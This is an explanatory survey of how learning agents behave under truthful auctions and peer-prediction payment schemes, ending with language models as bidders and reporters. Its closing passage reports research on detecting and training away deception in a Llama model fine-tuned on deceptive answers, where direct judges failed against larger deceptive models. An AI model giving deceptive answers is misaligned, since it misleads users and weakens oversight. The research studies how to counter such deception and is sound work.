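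3. From then on, the weaker bidder loses with every bid from 0 to 6. All of them earn zero, and their weights stop changing.
4. The stronger bidder's bids of 7, 8, 9 and 10 have always earned the same as one another, so it ends up making each of them a quarter of the time.

The weaker bidder keeps using every bid from 0 to 6, but somewhat favors higher bids because they won more of the early auctions. Its bid sets the price, which averages at least 3 but less than 6. In a simulation with values of 1 and 0.5, Kolumbus and Nisan found an average price of about 0.27.

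Both programs satisfy the no-regret condition, and any pair of bids they settle on is a Nash equilibrium. Truthful bidding is also stable for them in the weaker of the two senses. If the weaker program started with 99% of its weight on 6, it would keep at least that much there. But truthful bidding is not an attractor, because once the stronger program stops bidding low, underbidding no longer lowers the weaker program's payoff.

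The outcome also depends on how fast each program learns. The stronger bidder keeps bidding low for a number of auctions roughly proportional to $1/\eta_S$, where $\eta_S$ is its learning rate. Each of those auctions changes the weaker bidder's weights in proportion to that bidder's learning rate, $\eta_W$, so the total effect on the weaker bidder depends on $\eta_W/\eta_S$. Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues (2024) prove in *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* that the weaker bidder ends up underbidding if it learns no faster than the stronger bidder. It learns to bid truthfully if $\eta_W/\eta_S$ grows without limit as the series of auctions gets longer. They extend the underbidding result to a broad class of deterministic truthful auctions.

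### Misreporting to one's own software

Online advertisers often tell a program what an advertisement is worth to them and let it bid. Suppose an advertiser's true value is 0.4 and the rival's program has a value of 0.5. If the advertiser honestly reports 0.4, its program always loses. If it reports 1, the program nearly always wins, and at the simulated price of 0.27 the advertiser gains about 0.13 per auction.

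Against a rival that bid 0.5 every time, the same report would lose 0.1 per auction. Exaggeration is profitable here because the rival's program stopped learning while its bids were low. A higher report lowers the price further because the exaggerating program then makes even fewer of the low bids that its rival could learn from. An owner can therefore gain by misreporting to the software, even though no bidder can gain by misreporting to the auctioneer.

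In a first-price auction, by contrast, the winner pays its own bid, so an honest bid earns nothing and programs bid below their values. If two programs have values of 10 and 6 and the weaker one bids 3, the stronger one will try to win with 4. The weaker program can then win at 5 and earn 1, so it keeps learning and pushes the price up towards 6.

Kolumbus and Nisan prove a version of this for mean-based learners, which rarely choose a bid whose past total payoff is clearly lower than another's. If the pattern of bids settles, the stronger bidder wins almost every auction and pays close to the weaker bidder's value. Owners then have no lasting reason to mislead their software. *Nash Convergence of Mean-Based Learning Algorithms in First-Price Auctions* (2021) shows that bids can fail to settle when learners always choose the bid with the best record so far.

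The advantage of first-price rules may not extend beyond a single item. Kolumbus and Nisan also simulated a first-price auction in which two owners with equal values competed for two advertising slots of different quality. When the owners chose their reports strategically, the auctioneer received 11% of the total value, compared with 33% in the Nash equilibrium.

### Rivals that try every bid

The weaker bidder would keep learning if its rival sometimes bid low. Suppose the stronger program chooses a bid at random from 0 to 10 in a share $\varepsilon$ of auctions and bids above 6 in the rest. If the weaker program bids $d$ below its value of 6, its average loss per auction compared with truthful bidding is

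$$\frac{\varepsilon d^2}{22}.$$

Truthful bidding is now strictly best, but only by a small margin. If 1% of the stronger program's bids are random, bidding 5 instead of 6 loses about 0.00045 per auction, or 455 over a million auctions. A learner using multiplicative weights eventually favors 6 because it responds to the accumulated total. A learner using the logit rule on average payoffs, with a noise level of 0.2, would bid 5 almost as often as 6.

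*Convergence Analysis of No-Regret Bidding Algorithms in Repeated Auctions* (Feng, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2020) proves that exploration can lead to truthful bidding. In its model, each bidder's value changes at random from one auction to the next. All bidders start with a period of random bids and then use mean-based learning. During the random period, truthful bids accumulate a higher total payoff than any others. As bidders become truthful, their changing values keep their bids spread out, so untruthful bids continue to earn less than truthful ones. If the random period is long enough, each bidder bids truthfully with high probability at any later time.

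The proof requires every possible value to have some minimum chance of being the highest among a bidder's rivals. Kolumbus and Nisan's bidders never satisfy this condition, because their values are fixed. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that the important factor is whether the ranking of the bidders changes. An advertiser whose ranking varies gets much more information about its own best bid than one that the same rival always outbids, which gets little.

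If the bidders' own bids don't vary enough, the seller can add variation. In 1% of auctions, for example, the seller could pick one of the two bidders at random, draw a random price between 0 and 10, and sell to that bidder at that price if its bid is at least as high. A bidder that understates its value would miss some profitable purchases, and one that overstates it would sometimes buy at a loss. Aggarwal and colleagues show that mean-based learners become truthful in any auction where truthful bidding is strictly best whatever the rivals bid. Over a long series of auctions, a very small amount of randomness is enough.

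The seller gives up some revenue because the random sales sometimes fail or go to the lower bidder. Aggarwal and colleagues compare the seller's revenue over $T$ auctions with what truthful bidders would pay in a second-price auction. If the seller keeps the same rules throughout, the shortfall grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$. If the seller starts with random sales and later switches to an ordinary second-price auction, it grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$. For a million auctions, the shortfalls would be about 31,600 and 1,000, ignoring constants. The seller has to fix the switch date in advance so that bidders cannot influence it. After the switch, truthful bidding is again only weakly best, but the learners keep the preference for it that they have already developed.

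### Q-learning bidders

The best-known simulations of learning bidders seem to favour second-price rules. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) had pairs of Q-learners compete for an item that both valued at 1, with bids allowed from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. Over 1,000 runs of a million auctions each, the final price averaged 0.95 under second-price rules and 0.24 under first-price rules.

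This is consistent with Kolumbus and Nisan. The Q-learners had equal values, and their highest permitted bid was below those values. When both bid 0.95, each wins half the time and makes a small profit, which it would lose by bidding less. The truthful outcome is therefore a strict equilibrium, and neither bidder is in the position of the one with a value of 6.

Banchio and Skrzypacz then tested several explanations for the low first-price bids. They tried payment rules between the two formats, where the winner pays a weighted average of the two bids. None of these rules has a dominant strategy, but under those close to second-price the learners still always reached 0.95, so the lack of a dominant strategy was not the main cause of the low bids. Allowing only small changes in bids also made little difference. When the learners started at 0.4 and explored enough, second-price bids returned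 to the top while first-price bids stayed low.

The favoured explanation is that a first-price winner can increase its profit by lowering its bid to just above its rival's, while a second-price winner gains nothing by bidding less. First-price learners therefore tend to return to low bids together after exploring. In support of this explanation, artificially pushing learners towards low bids also reduced prices under second-price rules.

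The results also depended on feedback. These learners updated their estimate only for the bid they had just made. When Banchio and Skrzypacz told them the lowest winning bid, so that they could update every estimate, first-price bids rose to about 0.95. Kolumbus and Nisan's programs always get this feedback, which helps explain why their first-price bidders compete.

Later simulations suggest that the contrast between the formats is less general than these averages imply. According to *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023), the low first-price bids depend on the settings of the Q-values. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) finds that the format has a negligible effect on revenue with one kind of Q-learner. Second-price auctions earned more when the bidders were contextual bandits, which base each bid on the circumstances of the auction.

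### Weak dominance under evolution

Learning can stall in the same way outside auctions. In 1994 Tomas Sjöström designed a mechanism, or set of rules, that leads players to an outcome a planner wants, assuming they first discard weakly dominated strategies and then any that have become strictly dominated. Cabrales and Ponti (2000), in *Implementation, Elimination of Weakly Dominated Strategies and Evolutionary Dynamics*, asked whether gradual adjustment would also eliminate these strategies.

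The mechanism has Nash equilibria besides the honest one, some with very different payoffs, and populations can end up at them under replicator-like dynamics. Cabrales and Ponti show that this can happen even if every strategy is present at the start and the population begins some distance from the unwanted equilibrium.

A weakly dominated strategy can survive under the replicator equation. Suppose it earns 1 less than a better strategy against a share $z$ of opponents and the same against everyone else. The ratio of the worse strategy's frequency to the better one's then shrinks at rate $z$. If $z$ starts at 10% and decays as $0.1e^{-t}$, the ratio never falls by more than 9.5%. If mutation instead holds $z$ at 0.1%, the ratio halves about every 693 time units.

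Best-reply learners don't have this problem, because they switch to the better strategy however small its advantage. Cabrales and Ponti find that these learners reach the planner's outcome from any starting point where every strategy is in use. Replicator-like processes also sometimes eliminate weakly dominated strategies. *Evolutionary Selection against Iteratively Weakly Dominated Strategies* (Bernergård and Mohlin, 2019) gives conditions that guarantee this elimination and applies them to first-price auctions.

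Another remedy is to choose rules with no unwanted equilibria. In *Secure Implementation* (2007), Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato call a mechanism secure if truth-telling is a dominant strategy and every Nash equilibrium produces the intended outcome. The second-price auction fails this test, because a bidder with a value of 6 can win in equilibrium by bidding 10 while a rival with a value of 10 bids 0.

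Two flatmates who share a thermostat could use a secure mechanism. Each reports an ideal temperature, and they set the thermostat to the average. Each flatmate's discomfort is the square of the distance between the temperature and their true ideal. Each also pays a charge equal to the square of the distance between the temperature and the other's reported ideal. A report that is wrong by $d$ degrees moves the temperature by $d/2$ and raises the sum of discomfort and charge by $d^2/2$, whatever the other flatmate reports. A learner can therefore discover the mistake in any round.

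In *Secure Implementation Experiments* (2006), Timothy Cason and colleagues tested the idea in the laboratory by comparing a secure mechanism of this type with the pivotal mechanism, in which truth-telling is also a dominant strategy but unwanted equilibria exist. Participants chose dominant strategies significantly more often in the secure mechanism. This suggests that removing the unwanted equilibria makes truthful play easier for people to learn.

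### Exploration that depends on satisfaction

So far, exploration has helped truthful bidding by making false bids costly. It can also determine which equilibrium learners reach, if they explore more when their payoffs are low. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, October 2026) gives a theory of this effect for repeated interactions.

Each player in the model holds a belief about how the others behave and plays an approximate best response to it. From time to time, the player tests the belief against what the others have done and replaces it if the test fails. If the belief passes, the player still replaces it with probability $\xi^{f(V)}$, where $\xi$ is a small number, $V$ is the payoff the player expects and $f$ is an increasing function. With $\xi=0.01$ and $f(V)=V$, a player who expects 1 replaces the belief after 1% of passed tests, and one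 who expects 2 does so after 0.01%.

Exploration disrupts an equilibrium that pays two players 5 and 1 about fifty times as often as one that pays them 2 each, because the player who earns 1 explores often. Wang and Wu prove that as exploration and testing errors become rare, players spend almost all their time in approximate equilibria where the lowest value of $f(V)$ is as high as possible.

Players can also have different functions $f$. In *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games*, Yang and Wu (2025) showed for one-shot games that a player who explores more readily at a given payoff can steer the group towards equilibria that favour that player.

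This process doesn't inherently favor honesty. When Wang and Wu apply it to firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce, it leads the firms to collude if they are patient enough and can observe and remember enough of the past.

Collusion could displace truthful bidding in the same way. Two bidders who value the item at 10 and 6 earn 4 and 0 per auction when they bid truthfully. If they took turns winning at a price of zero, they would average 5 and 3, so the lowest payoff would be 3 instead of 0. Sufficiently patient bidders could sustain this arrangement by punishing anyone who broke it. If the theory carries over to such an auction, exploration of this kind would move bidders away from truthful bidding.

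### Language models as bidders

A language model that reads the rules can in principle work out the dominant strategy without feedback, but older models often failed to. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) gave models values between $0 and $49 in three-bidder second-price auctions. On average, the models bid below their values, by $0.50 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, $1.60 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, $3.30 for GPT-4o and $5.30 for Gemma 3 27B.

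People tend to overbid in second-price auctions. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 67% of human bids were above value and 6% were below. By contrast, 81% of GPT-4o's clearly off bids were too low.

Each auction was separate, with no feedback from earlier ones, so stalled learning cannot explain the models' errors. Many of the models' written plans followed the logic of a first-price auction, where bidding below value leaves room for profit. GPT-4o bid 82% to 88% of its value on average, whether the winner paid the highest, second-highest or third-highest bid. Shah and colleagues found no meaningful learning when they did show models the results of earlier auctions.

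Changing the format or the explanation helped more. Zhu and colleagues tried an ascending clock auction, in which the price rises and each bidder only decides whether to stay in or leave. GPT-4o's average shortfall dropped to $0.50 and Gemma's to $0.30. In the sealed-bid auction, a short description of what happens after a winning or losing bid cut the average size of the four models' errors from $3.20 to $1.29. Asking models to think about their opponents' bids made the errors larger.

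More capable models had little room to improve. The average error across GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash was only $0.03, and many of their plans included a proof that truthful bidding is a dominant strategy. But when Zhu and colleagues reworded the same payment rule as a "price to win" set by the other bids, Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to $8.70. Many of its plans treated the auction as first-price and correctly derived the best bid for that format. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini still bid truthfully.

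## Paying reporters for agreeing with each other

A student who grades classmates' essays risks nothing by giving them all the same mark, and the teacher may have no time to check, whereas a bidder who misreports a value can lose a bargain or overpay. Peer prediction is a family of payment rules that reward each reporter according to how their report compares with other people's reports on the same essay, restaurant or image. Honest observers of the same thing tend to see something similar, so the payments can reward honesty even when nobody knows the correct answer.

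Reporters can also agree without examining what they are reporting on. Peer-prediction schemes therefore have uninformative equilibria as well as the intended honest one, and learners may reach either kind.

### Paying for a match

The simplest scheme, output agreement, pairs two reporters on a task and pays each 1 if their reports match and 0 if they differ. Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes (2016), in *Measuring Performance Of Peer Prediction Mechanisms Using Replicator Dynamics*, asked which strategies a population of learners would end up using under this rule and several others.

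In their first example, half the essays are weak and half are strong, and each reader forms an impression of either 0 or 1. A reader's impression is 0 for 80% of weak essays and 1 for 90% of strong ones. Two readers of the same essay both have impression 0 with probability 0.325 and both have impression 1 with probability 0.425, so truthful readers agree 75% of the time. The table gives the average payment for each row's strategy.

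| | Partner is truthful | Partner always says 1 | Partner always says 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Always says 1 | 0.55 | 1 | 0 |
| Always says 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 1 |

Honesty is a strict equilibrium, because a lone deviator among truthful readers earns at most 0.55 instead of 0.75. But a population that always says 1 earns more than an honest one. If a share $x$ of readers is truthful and the rest always say 1, truth-telling pays better when

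$$0.75x+0.55(1-x) > 0.55x+(1-x), \quad\text{or}\quad x>\frac{0.45}{0.65}\approx 69\%.$$

A population that is 60% truthful therefore drifts away from honesty if everyone else says 1, but one that is only 50% truthful becomes honest if the other half splits evenly between always saying 1 and always saying 0. Careless readers endanger honesty when they agree on a report. When they split evenly, the two groups never match each other, so truthful readers earn 0.625 on average, against 0.525 for those who always say 1 and 0.475 for those who always say 0.

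When impressions are more lopsided, honest reporting may not be an equilibrium under output agreement. In another of Shnayder and colleagues' examples, readers see 1 in 60% of weak essays and 90% of strong ones. A reader who sees 0 expects a partner to see 1 with probability 0.66, so the reader does better by reporting 1.

### Subtracting the agreement that chance would produce

In 2013 Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a payment that removes the reward for saying the same thing every time. It compares a reader's report $r_i$ with the partner's report on the same essay, $r_j$, and with the partner's report on a different essay, $r_j'$:

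$$\mathbf 1[r_i=r_j]-\mathbf 1[r_i=r_j'],$$

where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the reports match and 0 otherwise. A reader who always says 1 is as likely to match the partner on one essay as on the other, and earns zero on average. In the first example, truthful readers match on the same essay 75% of the time and on different essays 50.5% of the time, so each earns 0.245.

Truthful readers now earn $0.245x$ when they make up a share $x$ of the population, while readers who give constant reports earn nothing. The truthful share therefore grows toward 100% from any mixture of the three strategies that includes some truthful readers. The uninformative state is still an equilibrium, since a lone truthful reader also earns zero, but it is unstable, and the population leaves it slowly, as it does the all-A state. Under the replicator equation, the truthful share takes about 420 time units to grow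 from 1% to 50%.

When there are more than two grades, paying only for exact matches can reward vagueness. Shnayder and colleagues give an example with three grades in which readers often confuse the lowest two. Honest readers each earn about 0.179. If everyone reports the middle grade as the lowest, each earns about 0.235, because the merged grade produces more agreement than chance would. Honesty is still a strict equilibrium, but it survives only if more than about 95% of readers are truthful when the rest merge the grades.

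Correlated agreement fixes this by counting two reports as a match whenever their grades occur together more often than they would by chance. With two positively correlated grades, it is identical to Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment. The designer needs to know which pairs of grades go together, but not how strongly. In the three-grade example, merging and honesty then earn the same. Shnayder and colleagues break such ties by assuming that a reader who has formed an impression needs slightly more effort to misreport it than to report it honestly. Without that difference in effort, readers could drift between honesty and merging.

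### Basins estimated from students' grades

To compare payment rules under more realistic conditions, Shnayder and colleagues used 325,523 peer assessments from 17 online courses. They fitted a model of the work's quality and students' impressions of it to each of 104 grading questions, most of which offered three or four grades. For each question and payment rule, they ran the replicator equation from 100 random mixtures of strategies and counted the runs that ended in honesty. The strategies included always giving the same grade, merging neighbouring grades, and grading one step too high or too low.

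Correlated agreement was among the most robust rules, while output agreement had smaller basins. Paying only for exact matches, with the correction for chance, gave results that varied widely between questions, because many students' grades resembled the example with two easily confused grades.

The logarithmic peer truth serum, another payment rule, did about as well as correlated agreement, but only with an unlimited number of graders per essay. It pays the logarithm of a ratio, which is the share of an essay's other graders who gave the same report divided by that report's share among all essays. The logarithm lowers the payment for low agreement more than it raises it for high agreement, so chance variation in a small group lowers an honest grader's expected payment. If everybody gives the same report, the ratio is always 1, so chance variation can't lower anyone's payment. With three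 other graders per essay, a realistic number for an online course, the rule was less robust, even though Shnayder and colleagues tested it against fewer dishonest strategies.

These comparisons depend on the fitted models, which treat the students' reports as their true impressions. But the students were not paid for their reports, and some may have graded without much thought. The comparisons also leave out the strategy of swapping the labels, where a reader says 1 after seeing 0 and 0 after seeing 1. Under correlated agreement with two grades, a population of swappers earns exactly as much as an honest one, and the rest switch to the strategy of whichever group is larger.

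### When readers see more than they can report

So far we have assumed that each reader has exactly as many possible impressions as there are grades. A real reader forms a finer view of an essay and must decide where "high" begins. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025) show in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* that this difference changes how stable honest reporting is.

In their main example, a reader's impression of an essay is a number, $X_i=Z+Z_i$. The essay's quality $Z$ is the same for all readers, the error $Z_i$ is specific to each reader, and both follow a standard normal distribution. Readers report "high" if their impression is above a threshold $t$ and "low" otherwise. Honest readers use the threshold the teacher announced.

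A reader with impression $x$ expects another reader's impression to average $x/2$, because half of any unusual impression is probably error. Under output agreement, the reader should say "high" if the partner is more likely than not to be above $t$, which is the case if $x/2>t$. The best reply to a threshold of $t$ is therefore

$$g(t)=2t.$$

Zero is an equilibrium, but the slope is 2, so any error doubles each round. If the teacher announces a threshold of 0.1, readers with impressions just above it expect their partners' impressions to be below it, so they report "low". The threshold moves to 0.2, then 0.4, and reaches 3.2 after five rounds, when readers call only about 1% of essays high. A threshold that starts slightly below zero becomes increasingly negative in the same way. As with the exaggerating speaker, slower adjustment delays this drift but doesn't prevent it.

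The problem does not appear in a model with two impressions. If readers knew only whether an essay was above or below 0.1, a reader who saw "high" would expect agreement with probability 0.64 and one who saw "low" with probability 0.69, so both would report honestly. But these probabilities are averages that include readers close to the threshold, who have a reason to misreport. Each reader who misreports gives the next one the same reason.

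More accurate readers would slow the process without reversing it. If two impressions had a correlation of 0.9 instead of 0.5, the best reply to a threshold of $t$ would be $1.11t$. Careless readers can also start the process. If 10% of readers mark every essay low, the balance point shifts from 0 to about −0.34, and a population that starts at a threshold of 0 moves towards calling every essay low.

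Output agreement works better when impressions form distinct clusters. When essays come from two well-separated groups and readers make small errors, Frongillo and colleagues find a stable threshold in the gap between the groups. Few readers have impressions near that threshold, so this case resembles Shnayder and colleagues' model, in which the honest equilibrium had its own basin of attraction.

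### What the multi-task payment repairs

Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment, a reader says "high" if the partner is more likely to say "high" about this essay than about a random one. In the normal example, the partner is below the threshold with probability $\Phi\bigl((t-x/2)/\sqrt{1.5}\bigr)$ on this essay and $\Phi(t/\sqrt2)$ on a random one, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Setting these equal gives a best reply of

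$$x=2\left(1-\sqrt{0.75}\right)t\approx 0.27t.$$

The slope is now below 1, so a threshold of 1 falls to 0.27, then to 0.07, and continues towards zero. Saying "low" about everything is now unstable. Readers who always say "low" also no longer shift the balance point, because they reduce the chance of hearing "high" equally on both essays.

The same stability that keeps reports from becoming meaningless also prevents the teacher from choosing the threshold. Whatever threshold the teacher announces, readers end up calling half of all essays high. A teacher who wanted to pass 80% of a class, or reserve "high" for the best tenth, could not sustain that standard with these payments. The Robust Bayesian Truth Serum, which also asks readers to predict others' reports, and a rule based on determinants are more elaborate, but Frongillo and colleagues find the same stable threshold for both. When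 essays fall into three well-separated clusters and errors are small, Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment supports two stable thresholds, but the teacher does not control how the essays cluster.

They propose asking readers for more grades than the teacher needs. In one version, readers choose among four grades, and neighbouring grades count as a match for payment. With the errors in the main example, the boundaries between grades settle at about −0.73, 0 and 0.73. The teacher can then treat the top one, two or three grades as "high", which passes about 30%, 50% or 70% of essays. Readers cannot gain by resisting the teacher's choice, because their payments depend only on the original four grades. The teacher's options are still limited, because the dynamics determine where the three boundaries lie.

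### Learners who change strategy between tasks

Most guarantees for multi-task payments assume that a reporter uses one strategy for every task. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) still describes this assumption as part of the standard model. Learners violate it because their strategies depend on what happened in earlier tasks.

*Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (Feng, Yu and Chen, 2022) studies two learners, Alice and Bob, who each see a signal of 0 or 1 in every round and then make a report. Their signals agree more often than they would by chance. Each learner chooses among four options: report truthfully, report the opposite, always say 1, or always say 0.

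They first show that it is not enough to assume no-regret learning, the condition that the losing bidder satisfied while underbidding. For every payment rule that depends on a fixed number of recent reports, some pair of no-regret learners never becomes truthful. Under correlated agreement, one such pair always reports 1. Because Bob's reports are then the same in every round, Alice would earn nothing with any of the four options, so she has no regret.

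Some payment rules penalise constant reports, so the general proof needs a less obvious pair of learners. Each learner invents signals with the same frequencies as the real ones. The learners divide time into increasingly long blocks, and in each block, each applies one of the four options to its invented signals, favouring options that would have earned more in earlier blocks. Since Bob's reports do not depend on his real signals, Alice's real signal predicts them no better than her invented one. Both learners' average regret goes to zero over time, although neither ever reports anything about the tasks.

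The positive result concerns learners that track what each option would have earned so far and give options with higher totals at least as much probability as those with lower totals. As one option's lead grows, the probability of choosing anything else must fall towards zero, fast enough that its sum over ever larger leads is finite. Multiplicative weights with a fixed learning rate satisfies these conditions. Feng and colleagues prove that under correlated agreement, two such learners almost surely either become truthful or both swap the labels permanently. The designer cannot tell these outcomes apart from the payments, but can if it knows, for example, whether 1 is the more common signal.

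The proof relies on a simple property of the payment. Saying 1 in every round earns Alice

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(\mathbf 1[\hat y_t=1]-\mathbf 1[\hat y_{t-1}=1]\bigr)=\mathbf 1[\hat y_T=1]-\mathbf 1[\hat y_0=1],$$

where $\hat y_t$ is Bob's report in round $t$. All the terms in between cancel, so the total never leaves the range from −1 to 1, however long the game lasts. The totals for truth-telling and swapping always add up to zero. Whichever of them is not negative therefore keeps at least a quarter of the probability, and constant reports can never take over.

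The last step is to show that the two learners end up with the same option. If Alice strongly favours truth-telling and Bob strongly favours swapping, both lose on average, so the lead each gives to their favoured option shrinks until at least one of them starts using both options again. There is then at least some fixed positive chance that a run of signals gives both learners a large lead for the same option. Each then tends to earn more from that option, so the leads grow, and with high probability they never disappear. If they do disappear, the process starts again, and the learners almost surely settle on the same option eventually.

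The last step uses the requirement that the probabilities have a finite sum. Without it, each learner's probability of choosing the leading option still tends to 1, but the learner might never entirely stop choosing other options. Feng and colleagues added this condition in a revised version after Sergey Alexeev found a gap in the original theorem.

An epsilon-greedy learner usually picks the option with the best record and otherwise picks at random. The theorem does not cover such a learner when its rate of random choices changes over time. Feng and colleagues simulated one whose rate was $1/(n+1)^2$ after $n$ rounds, along with several learners that the theorem does cover. They ran each pair of learners 400 times, with 800 rounds per run, and recorded how early the two settled on a common option.

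The revised paper warns that these simulations do not show convergence to truth-telling, because the measure also counts pairs that settle on the same constant report. The program also drew signals at frequencies that violate an assumption of the theorem. The epsilon-greedy learner barely explored. Its exploration rates add up to about 1.6 over a whole run, including 1 from the first round. The simulations therefore provide little evidence about learners who keep exploring.

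### People who learn to agree

The argument that people would choose the honest equilibrium depends on honesty being the obvious thing to coordinate on, especially for strangers who cannot talk to each other. *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested this with about 2,000 online workers.

In their game, children visit a house of unknown type, and each secretly receives either M&M's or gummy bears. A clown asks what they got and pays them according to everyone's claims. Children get gummy bears 55% of the time, and two children at the same house get the same candy 63% of the time. Groups of three or four played for 20 or 30 rounds and could see a summary of the others' past claims. The researchers inferred each player's strategy from the sequence of candies and claims, and a simpler method of classifying the games gave almost identical results.

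| Payment rule | Average pay if all are truthful | Pay if all make the same claim | Games that ended in an uninformative equilibrium | Games that ended truthful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match one other player, with a higher reward for M&M's | \$0.91 | \$1.50 or \$1.20 | 46% all claimed M&M's | 5% or fewer |
| Match one other player, with equal rewards | \$0.98 | \$1.50 | 36% all claimed gummy bears | under 4% |
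| Four players, no equilibrium where all claim the same | \$0.90 | \$0.80 | under 5% split three to one; 11% close to random claims | none |
| Four players, low pay for unanimity | \$0.50 | \$0.15 | under 2% all claimed M&M's | none |

With equal rewards, the payment is a rescaled version of output agreement, and the calculation from the essay example explains why honesty was fragile. Truth-telling beats always claiming gummy bears only if the chance that the other player is truthful exceeds about 85%. In a group of three, one player who always claims gummy bears reduces that chance to one half for the other two, so both do better by always claiming gummy bears too. The threshold for M&M's is about 75%, so honest play gives way more easily to gummy bears. Players did favour gummy bears, and some wrote afterwards that they had deliberately coordinated on the more common candy.

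The two rules for four players made unanimity unattractive and largely prevented it, but play did not become truthful in any game. Under the rule without a unanimous equilibrium, more than half of the players used a strategy close to random guessing, perhaps because they could not work out the payments. In a simulation of a similar rule, Shnayder and colleagues found attractors very close to the unanimous states, even though those states were no longer equilibria.

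When workers instead received a flat \$0.90 per round, two thirds were truthful throughout. Gao and colleagues conclude that peer prediction may do harm where honesty takes no more effort than strategic behaviour. But workers on flat pay also played alone and saw nobody else's claims, so the difference may not be due to pay alone. Looking at a candy takes no effort, so the experiment also does not show whether flat pay would persuade anyone to read an essay carefully. Shnayder and colleagues also mention an experiment more favourable to peer prediction, in which workers did not appear to coordinate on uninformative reports. They suggest that coordination was harder because workers had many possible reports to choose from.

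The instructions may also have contributed. The researchers made clear that any claim was acceptable and avoided words such as "lying", so that workers would not fear punishment by the platform for misreporting. *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms* (Brown, Park and Velez, 2026) shows that such wording can matter a great deal, though in a different kind of game.

Their participants played workers who were either beginners or experts, and whose reports determined their tasks and salaries. A beginner could never gain by being the only one to lie, but two workers did better if both claimed to be experts. With neutral labels such as "Option A", both chose the expert option in 61% of cases. When workers had to type a sentence such as "I am an expert", this happened 38 to 39 percentage points less often, after adjusting for the mix of worker types. In the version with only two options, beginners chose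 truthfully 65% of the time when they had to type the sentence, up from 20% with neutral labels.

An aversion to lying acts as a small penalty, so it can make an honest report strictly best when it was only tied for best. Brown and colleagues also tried to weaken the dishonest equilibrium through payoffs alone, by adding an option that made claiming expertise slightly risky for beginners. With neutral labels, this reduced the dishonest outcome by only about 11 points, which was not statistically significant. Lies in their experiment also hurt a third participant, who played the employer, and this may have strengthened the aversion.

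### Effort and cheap cues

Correlated agreement removes the reward for constant reports, but it still rewards any other pattern that reporters share, whether or not it comes from careful judgement. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) base a general objection on this in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*. Judging an essay's quality takes effort, while its length or formatting is visible at a glance and looks the same to everyone.

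In the first essay example, honest readers earn 0.245 under correlated agreement, minus the cost of reading. If all readers instead report 1 for essays longer than the median and 0 for the rest, they always match on the same essay and match half the time on different ones, so each earns 0.5 without reading anything. If length is unrelated to quality, a lone honest reader among them earns nothing and still has to read the essays. So grading by length is a strict equilibrium that pays more than honesty.

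If reading costs 0.05, honesty does better than grading by length only when more than about 74% of readers are honest. The multi-task payment therefore removes the coordination problem for constant reports but not for grading by length. Shnayder and colleagues' basins and Feng and colleagues' theorem do not show this, because their reporters can base their reports only on the signal that the designer wants.

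Gao and colleagues prove that the problem extends to every payment rule that uses only the reports and doesn't require knowing how the signals are distributed. Such a rule cannot distinguish one shared signal from another. If the signal the designer wants takes effort to observe and others take none, there are always situations in which every reporter prefers an equilibrium based on an effortless signal.

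Their remedy is to check a random share $p$ of reports against a trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant, and to pay a flat amount for the rest. The other reporters no longer affect anyone's payment. If a checked report earns $y_h$ on average after careful reading and $y_l$ when the reader relies on a cheap cue, honesty is a dominant strategy once

$$p\,(y_h-y_l)\ge c,$$

where $c$ is the cost of reading. Suppose a checked report earns the correlated-agreement payment with the assistant as partner, and assistants are as accurate as honest readers. Then $y_h$ is 0.245 and $y_l$ is zero, and at a cost of 0.05 the teacher must check about 20% of reports.

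Correlated agreement could extract some information from unchecked reports, but paying for it also rewards grading by length. If unchecked reports earned this payment instead of a flat amount, the teacher would have to check about 61% of reports before honesty paid readers as much as grading by length. Gao and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, flat pay never requires more checks than combining checks with any of the peer-prediction rules of this type that they knew of. They require peer prediction to make honesty the best equilibrium for everyone. A teacher who accepted honesty as one equilibrium among several could check less.

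Spot checks also suit learners, because a careless reader loses money on average whatever the others do. They resemble the random sales that made truthful bidding strictly best in the auction. But spot checks require a trusted evaluator who can judge the work, and they assume that careful reading reveals more than the low-effort cue does.

### Language models as reporters

A trusted evaluator is hardest to find when a language model's answers are too difficult for people or weaker models to check. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use peer prediction to rank and train models in this situation. A separate model, called the expert, estimates how likely one model is to give its answer $A_t$, both before and after seeing another model's answer $A_s$. The second model's score is

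$$\log \Pr(A_t\mid A_s)-\log \Pr(A_t).$$

For example, if seeing $A_s$ raises the estimate from 20% to 60%, the score is $\log 3\approx1.1$. As in correlated agreement, an answer the expert could have predicted anyway adds little.

To test the score as a training signal, Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which reduced its accuracy. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer those with high peer-prediction scores over those with low ones, with a 135-million-parameter model as the expert. This training restored most of the lost accuracy and did better than asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly. In separate tests, direct judges were worse than random guessing at identifying deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, whereas peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than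 a hundredfold.

A small expert may be adequate because it only has to detect when one answer makes another less surprising, without judging which is right. Independent honest answers tend to make each other less surprising. The method therefore depends on most of the answers being honest, or at least on the dishonest ones having little in common. In the training experiment, only one of the four copies of Llama that supplied answers was instructed to deceive.

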